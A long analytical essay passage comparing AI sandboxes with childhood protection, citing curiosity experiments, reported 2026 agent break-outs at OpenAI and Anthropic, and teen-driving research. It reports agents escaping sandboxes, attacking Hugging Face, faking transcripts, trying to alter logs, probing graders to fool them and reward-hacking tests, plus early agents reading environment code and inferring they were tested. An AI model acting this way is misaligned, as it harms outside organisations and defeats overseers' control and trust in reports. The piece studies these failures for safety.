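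Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file about curiosity and with much shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of things these agents did. They could have missed a moderate difference, because the sample was small and a language model made the comparison by sorting the agents' notes into a fixed list of activities. The five agents also kept some encouragement to explore. They still received the messages telling them to continue, and their note template still had places for hypotheses and for techniques they had verified.

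Changing the underlying system made a much bigger difference than changing the instructions. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full text about being curious but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern on the ground. These agents also ran in different assistant software, so the models may not fully explain the difference.

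The text about curiosity therefore had little effect. The Claude agents still explored without it, and the others did not explore as widely even with it. This is discouraging for the proposal, because editing an instruction would be the easiest way to lower a language model's curiosity at deployment. But the experiment is a limited test of that method, because the experimenters removed encouragement without telling any agent to stop exploring, and they never changed the instructions partway through an agent's thirty hours. A direct order to leave unfamiliar things alone might work better.

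Cloos and colleagues want an agent's curiosity to turn on or off largely according to where it is. They compare an agent to a child, who should be free to play in a suitable setting and do as she is told elsewhere, and they say a robot in a factory should not improvise. Their early runs show why the setting matters. Before they added a sandbox around each agent, some agents read the program code that defined the island, or came across other agents' runs and began to interact with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

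### What the agents learned, and where they kept it

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen agents four goals, with an hour on a new island for each goal. They gave the same goals to thirteen new agents that ran on the same model but had blank notes.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
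| Get objects onto the Spire, the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar to the newcomers | Similar to the experienced agents |

The twelve cubes on the island are enough for only two five-cube towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes. Nearly all the experienced agents had learned this while they had no goal. The two newcomers that built more than two towers must have learned it during their hour, while working on a goal that needed it. This is the instrumental curiosity Byrnes describes, and it led far fewer agents to the discovery.

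Having thirty hours to look around also helped. The comparison was between thirty hours of free activity and none, so we can't tell whether free activity teaches more than thirty hours of assigned tasks would.

The experienced agents and the newcomers had identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so everything the experienced agents had learned was in their notes. To confirm this, the experimenters erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes. Over five one-hour attempts, its average fell from six towers to two, and its results on the other three goals did not change.

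Some agents had also discovered that a cube flies much higher if the agent throws it in the middle of a jump. Cloos and colleagues hadn't known that their simulator allowed this. Another AI system, which wrote the code, had added the effect without being asked. When they erased the trick from one agent's notes, the time it took to land a cube on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But the agent got better at moving objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

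Mistakes also stayed in the notes. One agent wrote that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them into position. After the experimenters erased this, it built taller towers. Another recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised against wasting time on it. That agent never got onto a platform, in thirty hours or in the tests that followed, while the other twelve did so by jumping.

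A system whose weights are frozen, so that training no longer changes them, can still learn for as long as it runs if it can write notes and read them later. It can pick up techniques that nobody tested before deployment, as well as false beliefs. Setting β to zero to remove the curiosity reward doesn't help here, since the agents on the island had no such reward.

Designers could prevent this learning by erasing the notes after every session, and the newcomers' results suggest roughly how much ability the system would lose. It may be better to let the system keep its notes and have someone read them. Notes are easier to inspect than weights, and the erasures show that deleting a few lines can remove one skill and leave others intact. But the agents seldom deleted anything and their files grew steadily, so reviewers would have a lot to read after a system had run for a year.

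### Learning from other people's exploring

A machine may not need to be curious even in the sandbox. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that animals play because, unlike machines, they can't have skills copied into their brains. A kitten has to learn to pounce through practice, but the makers of a robot cat could train one set of weights and copy it into every new body. Each robot would then need only a few seconds or minutes to adjust to its own legs.

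The robots could also pool their experience, so that each learned from the others. They could learn from people's enormous record of their own exploring too, which by the essay's guess includes hundreds of thousands of years of video of things like idiotic stunts. That record may contain enough exploration and mistakes for a machine to learn most of what it needs by studying it.

Where exploring is still necessary, the essay suggests dividing it among a large fleet of robots. Each robot would commit to one theory of how the world works and act on it until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, and a central model would learn from the results. The fleet would explore thoroughly, though no single robot would be curious. This is close to the honeybees' division of labour between scouts and workers, but quite unlike a protected childhood, because it treats the explorers as expendable. That would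 be reasonable in a sandbox, but outside one, a robot acting on a false theory might destroy other things as well as itself.

The essay is right that machines need far less exploration per individual than children do. If a thousand robots share one set of weights, they can share one childhood, and their builders can afford to spend a lot on making it safe. The builders would also have to be more careful about what the robots learned, because all thousand would share any bad habit.

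I find the claim about human records less convincing for unfamiliar places. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned from a great deal of human writing before it reached the island, yet most of the newcomers didn't find the rock trick in an hour. A technique that depended on an accident in the simulator's code could not have been in any human record. Records can probably replace much of a machine's exploring around familiar hazards such as electrical sockets and deep water, where exploring is also most dangerous, but a machine that has to work somewhere new will still have to try things.

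Recent training methods for language models mix the two approaches. As Cloos and colleagues describe them, several systems have a language model invent its own training problems, which gives it some choice over what it explores. The designers then select or reward the results by a fixed standard. In *OS-Genesis* (2025), which trains agents to operate computers, the standard is a score for each sequence of actions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), it is whether a program can run and check the answer. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) instead prompts an agent to propose its own tasks as a regular step. Only the methods that reward results during training have anything like a β to turn down, and even with those methods the tendency to explore may outlast the reward. Cloos and colleagues suggest using the older research on curiosity rewards to strengthen the models' own urge to play, which would make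 that urge harder to weaken later.

### Systems that have to keep learning

The proposal assumes that designers want less exploration after deployment. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, objects that designers generally want deployed systems to keep learning, which means exploring and sometimes taking actions that turn out not to be the best, a few of which would be catastrophic. He sees this as one of three problems with relying on a sandbox, along with the simulation gap and the designers' loss of control over what the system learns from. His example of the last is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist language from its users.

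Barrington's remedy is to leave the system free to explore but forbid certain acts absolutely, however much reward they promise. The system would choose in two stages. It would first compare its options by how badly each is expected to violate its duties, such as the duty not to kill. It would then compare the value of only those options that tied for best. In the reward formula, β and everything it multiplies would belong to the second stage, so no amount of curiosity reward could outweigh a prohibition. Task reward couldn't outweigh one either, so the remedy also deals with the risks that an agent takes when β is zero. He thinks the system would miss very little, because acts terrible enough to forbid are very unlikely to be the best ones.

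A rule like this has trouble with small risks. Driving to the supermarket carries a tiny chance of killing someone, so a system that refused every such risk could hardly do anything. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation. Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the system rounds to the nearest thousandth. An act with a 4 in 10,000 chance of killing one person has an expected violation of −0.0004, which rounds to zero, so the system may do it if it is useful enough. If the act had the same chance of killing a thousand people, the expected violation would be −0.4 and the system would have to choose something safer.

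The prohibition also has to cover the right acts. Barrington warns that a system forbidden to kill people might instead make them so miserable that they kill themselves. To obey the rule, a system must also be able to tell which acts are deadly, so it still needs the accurate beliefs about danger that Cohen and colleagues expect a child to have by the end of childhood.

The rounding is a particular problem for exploration, which consists of many small risks. If a system ran 5,000 different experiments, each with that 4 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, every experiment would round to zero, but the expected number of deaths would be two. Barrington proposes rounding more finely as the system uses up its allowance of risk, so an experiment it could have run on its first day might be forbidden by its hundredth. The system would need a reliable record of every risk it had already taken.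 An agent that started afresh each hour, like the ones on the island, would have to find that record in its notes, and the designers would be wise to keep a copy that the agent couldn't edit.

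## Do AI training environments limit consequences as a caregiver does?

Caregivers keep the young away from the worst hazards, watch them, step in when something goes wrong, repair the damage and introduce danger gradually. For premise 4 to hold, a sandbox has to do these jobs for a machine. It also has to protect other people from the learner, which is seldom a worry with toddlers because they can do little harm. In 2026, AI agents at two leading companies broke into other organizations' computers during tests, and the incident reports show which jobs the sandboxes failed to do.

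### What designers intend a sandbox to do

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit ways to isolate and monitor them, intervene, and keep evidence. It gives the example of a warehouse robot on a test stand, with a real gripper and a simulated warehouse.

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that do office work, such as correcting a company's accounts and filing its tax returns. It proposes computer systems that let an agent explore on a branch, which is a separate copy of the data, and that roll back changes that turn out badly. Together, branching and rollback would limit the consequences of an agent's mistakes as a caregiver limits those of a child's.

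| Job | In the toddler's kitchen | In a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | The knives are out of reach | A guarded work area and a separate network enclose the robot |
| Watching | Her father is in the room | Instruments record the gripper's force and the timing of commands |
| Stepping in | He takes the keys away near the socket | A safety relay trips if the gripper presses too hard |
| Repair | He clears up and she starts again | Operators discard the agent's copy of the data and make another |
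| Graded danger | She gets a blunt knife before a sharp one | Builders move from simulation to real hardware, then to supervised trials |

Doing four of these jobs well doesn't make up for doing the fifth badly. Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about how a system will behave in deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. If the builders have excellent evidence that the robot recognizes people but poor evidence that its emergency stop works in time, then under this rule they have only weak support for claiming that it is safe to work beside.

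The safeguards also need to be independent. Singh and colleagues point out that a stop command is no use if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands. Suppose two safeguards each fail in one dangerous moment out of a hundred. Both will fail in about one out of 10,000 if their failures are independent, but may fail in one out of a hundred if they rely on the same software.

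Having an agent work on a copy of a system protects only the parts that were copied. Ang and colleagues describe how a single request from an agent to a web service can start background jobs and call on outside companies' systems. Operators can restore accounts to last week's version, but they can't take back a tax return once it has been sent. They would have to hold such actions until someone approved them, and the agent would then learn less about the consequences.

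### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure began with agents that couldn't do their assigned tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, it started on 8 May 2026, when an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet. The agent had no internet access, so it tried unsuccessfully to get out through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Others found the note and left their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

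In June, OpenAI was also running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. These agents took administrator control of the package service, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

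By the next day, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. It also found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

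The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used login credentials they found exposed online. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems. It connected the two incidents the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

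### Which protections failed

The agents had to install software to do their tasks, so OpenAI left an opening in the barrier, a service that could fetch packages from the internet for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. A stair gate works because a toddler can't figure out the latch, whereas these agents were better at finding flaws in the service than the people who had built the barrier.

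OpenAI had automated monitors that could read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. People could not have kept up by reading every message, since 70,000 messages in five days is about one every six seconds.

METR's investigators had the same difficulty. They used AI assistants to read about 1,300 transcripts and found that the assistants often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled its investigators. A parent who had to rely on one child to report what the others had been doing would have a similar problem.

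The agents also interfered with the record of their actions. They faked command results in at least 96 of METR's transcripts, though the fakes METR noticed were small, obvious tests. OpenAI also observed agents trying to alter the record, but reports that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs.

Even when OpenAI's staff saw a problem, they didn't always stop it. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. An internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access by late May, but the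 leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is much faster than three weeks, but at July's average rate the agents would exchange nearly 600 messages in an hour. Unlike a toddler, who is slower than her father, these agents are faster than their overseers, who would need a system that stops a run automatically. OpenAI says it is working towards this.

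Rebuilding the package service was only a partial reset, because it cleared the old message board but did not change the learner. The agents that built the new board ran on a model that had been in training while the old board was in use. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found files left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. A reset by OpenAI also could not undo what had happened at Hugging Face.

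OpenAI did not introduce the danger gradually either. To measure the most its models could do, it removed the usual cybersecurity safeguards and let some agents work far longer than its products allow. It also gave the agents tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When a pup can't manage a scorpion, a meerkat helper sometimes disables the scorpion further, but the agents got no such help, and they rarely gave up.

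OpenAI later found in tests that the instructions and surrounding software ChatGPT normally uses could reduce the likelihood of agents breaking into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI could therefore have begun with these protections in place and removed them one at a time, though it would eventually have had to remove them all to find out what the model could do without them.

### What the agents wanted to know

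The agents could have passed their tests without attacking Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours they had found a general way to work out the flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents spent the following days trying to learn how this imagined scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find records of other test runs there.

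METR concludes that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on cheating by looking up solutions. The evidence for either view is mostly the agents' written reasoning, much of it summarized by METR's unreliable assistants. Both views could also be right about different agents. Greenblatt found that agents most often joined the attack to learn about the scorer, but some wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials that the whole group could use.

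Either way, the agents wanted information because they thought it would help them pass. This instrumental curiosity would remain even if designers set β to zero. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) also thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do. We might say the same of a toddler with a bunch of keys, but her father limits what she can find out by trying, and OpenAI's sandbox did not limit its agents in this way.

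Training had probably made the problem worse. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents in a sandbox were learning that looking for gaps in sandboxes could earn them a reward. A child whose caregiver gave her a biscuit each time she got past the stair gate would similarly learn to look for ways past it.

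### Many learners at once

A parent usually watches a few children, while METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. Large numbers make watching harder and can also make dangerous exploration more attractive.

The lever game shows why. If a bad new lever would jam the machine permanently, a single player with ten pulls does better with the old lever, which earns 50 points, than by trying the new one, which averages 45. Suppose two players have identical machines, and one tries the new lever while the other waits to see what happens. If the lever is good, they both use it and earn 90 each. If it jams the machine, the player who tried it earns nothing and the other earns 50 from the old lever. Together they average 115 points, compared with 100 if they both use the old lever.

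The player who goes first still averages only 45 points, so to go first she has to care about the other player's score. Many of OpenAI's agents behaved as though they cared about other agents' scores. METR describes agents that ended their own runs early, or risked ruining them, so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant until others urged it on, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Gopnik counts it as an advantage of childhood that the child who explores grows up to be the adult who benefits, whereas these agents got around the free-rider problem by acting for the group.

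They also talked each other out of their doubts. One agent recognized that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. When the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined in. A few refused, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A sandbox that safely contains one agent may therefore fail to contain a thousand, because they can share discoveries and give each other reasons to continue.

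### When the sandbox was not closed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations in six runs dating back to April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment had left the connection open, so they didn't have to escape the environment to reach those systems.

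In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Each time, it realized that the system was real and continued the attack.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. In the remaining run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

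Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a developer that checked 3,000 runs would have an 88 per cent chance of finding none.

These agents made the mistake we would expect from a system that judges for itself whether it is in a sandbox. Having designers set β according to where they install the system was meant to prevent this, but these designers also wrongly believed the environment was closed, so they would have set β high. A child would be in the same position if her father believed the stove was a toy and told her so.

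Anthropic points out that cybersecurity tests commonly include realistic details, so a model can't tell from a realistic target that it has left the exercise. Making a simulation more realistic narrows the gap between it and the real world, but also removes the clues that a system could use to recognize where the simulation ends. Toddlers don't have this problem because they explore real places, such as the kitchen.

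### Can better engineering fix this?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims match what people intend). On this view, developers can fix the problem by checking internet connections before each test, telling the model which systems it may attack, and monitoring runs as they happen. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped by itself, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

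Much of OpenAI's record supports the same reply, because it describes failures that could have been prevented without a scientific breakthrough. Existing monitors would have caught the activity, ChatGPT's usual instructions would have made it much less likely, and the staff on call could have stopped the run in June.

Other evidence suggests that fixing configurations won't be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorized actions. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed "misalignment of this severity". The company has since added a test in which the sandbox is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across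 the major AI companies.

Better engineering can probably make such break-ins much rarer, but it will also restrict what agents can do in the sandbox. OpenAI could have kept its agents from using the package service by removing it, as it did for a time after the incident, but agents that can't install software can't practise or demonstrate much ordinary programming. Anthropic wants the field to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access during testing against its risks. A library of packages copied in advance, similar to Ang and colleagues' branches, would avoid some of this conflict, as long as agents couldn't use it to reach each other or the outside world. But it wouldn't help agents learn to deal with websites that change or people who reply.

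The companies did slow down while they made repairs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's pause on 18 August. The pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, and the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. OpenAI set its strictest security requirements for its Astra models and all cybersecurity work, and left many of those workloads paused until they could meet the requirements.

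Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. OODA Loop reports that most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pauses at the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

### What the overseer stands to gain

Most caregivers are related to the young they protect, so they also lose when the young are injured. An AI developer gains from a more capable model, but when an agent breaks out, part of the damage falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. In the lever game, exploring benefited the player and the mechanic together only if each repair took fewer than 35 points from the mechanic. A developer whose agents damage other people's machines has less reason to weigh those people's losses against its own gains.

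Caregivers aren't perfectly careful, even with their own kin. Hungry cheetah mothers give their cubs less practice, and parents use cradleboards partly for their own convenience. Developers have commercial reasons to be careful, because they lose customers, time and public trust when an incident comes to light. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams paused new features. OpenAI writes that its own precautions caused significant costs and delays to its research.

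Competition makes it harder for a developer to pause training. A developer that stops for a month may fall behind one that doesn't, whereas a father who calls his daughter away from the river loses nothing if the neighbours let their children stay. The developer therefore has a reason to want everyone to slow down together. In its blog post about the incidents, which Axios quotes, Anthropic supports a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace.

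Within a company, the same pressure can affect whoever decides whether to stop a suspicious run, because stopping it delays the work immediately while the harm is still uncertain. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

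## Does what is learned under protection hold when protection ends?

Parents withdraw protection over many years, so researchers can seldom compare a child's behaviour just before and just after it ends. Learning to drive is an exception. In much of the United States, a teenager practises for months with a parent in the passenger seat, then gets a licence and may drive the same car on the same roads alone. How her driving changes is a fair test, in humans, of the argument's sixth premise, that what a learner learns under protection still holds without it.

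### Alone in the car

Pnina Gershon and colleagues followed 90 teenagers in Virginia from the start of the learner period through their first year of driving alone. Cameras and sensors in the family cars recorded every trip, including those of 131 parents. The researchers counted crashes and near-crashes, in which the driver avoided a collision only by a last-moment manoeuvre.

Teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near-crash in their first three months with a licence as in their last three months with a permit, according to a summary by the United States' child-health institute (NICHD), *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*. They were also four times as likely to brake suddenly, accelerate rapidly or turn hard.

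While their parents sat beside them, the teenagers crashed or nearly crashed about 1.7 times as often as the adults. The sample was too small to rule out an equal rate, so the researchers called the two groups similar. In the teenagers' first year of driving alone, their rate was about 6.5 times the adults'.

Some of this gap probably comes from a lack of skill. A parent who says "watch that van" is doing part of the driving, and the learner may never notice how much. Gershon commented that "there are some skills that teenagers cannot learn until they are on their own." Some of the gap looks more like choice, because the teenagers drove more riskily by day and on dry roads than at night or in the wet. Evidently they could be more careful when the danger was obvious.

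NICHD also reports no decline in the crash and near-crash rate over the first year, which is discouraging for the idea that practice alone repairs what supervised practice missed. The AAA Foundation reports a more hopeful result from New Jersey records, in which drivers who had held a licence for longer crashed less than others of the same age.

### What a clean supervised record shows

Suppose Maya has about one near-crash a month whether or not her father is in the car, while Tom has one a month with his father beside him and eight a month alone. After six months of supervised practice, their records look the same, and another six months would not help their fathers tell them apart.

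A single month of driving alone would distinguish a driver like Maya from one like Tom. If near-crashes happen at random at these rates, a driver like Maya gets through a month alone without one about 37 per cent of the time, and a driver like Tom about once in 3,000 months. A month alone without a near-crash is therefore about 1,100 times likelier for Maya, whereas any number of such months with a parent is equally likely for both. Good conduct under supervision is weak evidence about conduct without it because the supervision may be causing the good conduct.

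Cameras were running in the Virginia cars throughout, so the teenagers were never entirely unobserved, but a camera can't react to a mistake or take away the keys as a parent can. *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents*, a review, describes an experiment in which some teenagers got immediate feedback from a monitor in the car. Others got the same feedback, and their families also received weekly reports and could look up their scores. Involving the families worked better.

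Teenagers can still learn something lasting during the learner period. In *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk During the First Year*, Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues studied 82 of the same teenagers to find what distinguished those who later crashed. Twenty-eight had at least one crash that damaged property or was reported to the police. To measure mistakes, research assistants watched a random half-minute from every five minutes of each learner's first and last ten hours of practice.

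Teenagers who made more control errors in their first ten hours of driving, such as losing command of the car, crashed less once they drove alone. An increase of about six and a half observed errors was associated with a 54 per cent lower crash rate. Those who practised regularly also crashed less, while those who made more abrupt manoeuvres as learners crashed more. Total distance driven had no clear effect.

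Ehsani and colleagues suggest that beginners learn from errors that aren't catastrophic, which is close to the Aka mother's view of small cuts. The study can't establish this, because nobody assigned learners to make mistakes. Parents who let a beginner try harder roads may have seen more errors and also raised more capable drivers. Only 28 teenagers crashed, so a few families could have changed the result considerably.

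### Licences in stages

Graduated licensing laws are meant to end a new driver's protection gradually. She first practises under supervision, then may drive alone with limits on late-night driving, on carrying several young passengers, or both. A full licence comes later. This is roughly how meerkat helpers gradually introduce pups to scorpions, though drivers advance mostly by age and time spent at each stage.

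Graduated driver licensing programmes reduce crashes while they apply. Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* reviewed 34 studies and found reductions everywhere the programmes were studied. In the five studies that allowed the comparison, crashes among sixteen-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5 per cent in the first year. The reviewers could not say which parts of the programmes were responsible.

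Results for older teenagers are less favourable. Masten, Foss and Marshall examined fatal crashes in all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. According to their abstract, reproduced in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), the stronger programmes were associated with a 26 per cent lower rate of fatal crashes among sixteen-year-old drivers but a 12 per cent higher rate among eighteen-year-olds. For ages sixteen to nineteen together, the difference was 3 per cent and could have been due to chance.

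Eighteen-year-olds have more fatal crashes than sixteen-year-olds, so a smaller percentage change at eighteen can cancel much of a larger, opposite change at sixteen. At the average rates in the study, 26 per cent at sixteen is about seven fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year, and 12 per cent at eighteen is between five and six.

One explanation is that the restrictions postponed some of the dangerous learning, such as driving friends home at midnight for the first time. Another is that more teenagers waited until eighteen, when most states' rules no longer applied, and started driving with little training. Foss argued in UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011) that the stronger programmes were still better overall, since they saved many more sixteen-year-olds without a matching rise in deaths at eighteen.

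Ohio's records fit the second explanation fairly well. Applicants under eighteen there must take lessons with a professional instructor, complete fifty hours of practice and hold a permit for six months. At eighteen they can skip all of it. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed people who first applied in 2018, and found these crash rates per 1,000 new drivers:

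| Age when licensed | First two months | First year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 27.2 | 130.5 |

After adjusting for test results, time with a permit, and neighbourhood income and education, Walshe and colleagues still found a 27 per cent lower crash rate for sixteen-year-olds than for eighteen-year-olds in the first two months. But drivers who started at twenty-one or later had hardly any of the required training either and did about as well as the sixteen-year-olds, so maturity evidently makes up for some missing training. The rates are also per driver, not per mile, so part of the younger drivers' advantage may come from being kept off the road at night. Because the reasons for late starters' high crash rates remain unclear, the Governors Highway Safety Association began a project on the question, described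 in its *Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young Drivers* (2025).

Some US states let young drivers move to the next licensing stage only if their record is clean. NHTSA's *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015) found that programmes with this condition had crash rates 21 per cent lower at sixteen and 15 per cent lower at seventeen. States usually adopt several rules at once, so the condition may not be the cause. Studies that isolated the length of the permit period found that making learners wait up to six months had no reliable effect.

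### Too much protection

The rise in deaths at eighteen may mean that protection can leave the young untrained. Few of the meerkat pups fed on egg could kill a scorpion afterwards. Researchers can't run that experiment on children, so they have studied how parents behave and how their children are doing.

Olofson and Schoppe-Sullivan (2022), in *Same Behaviors, Different Outcomes*, filmed 57 fathers and 55 mothers with their one-year-olds for five minutes on a play structure with a slide, a tunnel and a small climbing wall. Raters scored how much each parent challenged the child, stood back and let the child try things, or was overprotective. They defined overprotection as exaggerated worry where there was no real risk, so catching a falling child would not count.

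Toddlers whose fathers stood back more and worried less had fewer internalizing problems, such as anxiety and withdrawal. The same behaviour in mothers showed no such link. Mothers who challenged their children's self-control, for instance through boisterous play, had toddlers with fewer problems such as aggression.

Olofson and Schoppe-Sullivan review earlier studies with similar findings. Children of overprotective parents tend to be more anxious, and children who engage in rough-and-tumble play with their fathers tend to have fewer emotional and behavioural problems. Children who take physical risks in their father's presence have fewer internalizing problems than either timid or reckless children.

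Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. An anxious toddler may make her father hover, or she may have inherited her anxiety from him. The 2022 study was small and compared several kinds of parenting with several outcomes, so one or two of the links it found could be due to chance. It also didn't follow the children until they met real danger without their parents, which is what the sixth premise is about. The meerkat experiment gives better evidence that removing every hazard removes a skill, but only for one skill in one species.

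### Pedestrians who always use the crossing

A teenager learns to drive by practising on real roads, whereas the self-driving car in Barrington's example of sandbox training learns in a simulation to avoid hitting pedestrians. No simulation includes everything that matters, so a way of driving that works there may fail on real roads.

Suppose the builders of the simulation made every pedestrian cross at a marked crossing. The car could learn to slow down for people or for white stripes. Both rules earn the same reward in the simulation, so more simulated trips would not show which one the car had learned. If it learned to slow down for stripes, it might not slow down on a real, unmarked street when a man steps out between two parked vans.

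Unlike the teenager's failure, this one doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. The car's training never required it to learn the right thing. Builders can reduce the problem by varying where simulated people walk, what they wear and how they are lit, but they can only vary what they think of, and much of the danger comes from conditions they didn't anticipate.

The gap also hides useful behaviour because, as Barrington points out, some real-world solutions cannot arise in a simulation, much as some driving skills don't develop until the parent gets out of the car. His absolute prohibitions would give some protection, because a ban on a very harmful act still applies if training has accidentally taught the act. But a ban on hitting pedestrians would do little to stop a car that had failed to recognize the man as a pedestrian.

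### Cheating where it harms nobody

Even a perfectly realistic sandbox can teach the wrong lesson if it rewards the wrong act. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing the task the reward was meant for. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learned when it learned to reward hack.

The researchers started with a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to make the program quit early with the code that signals success, so the grader recorded a pass even though the work was not done.

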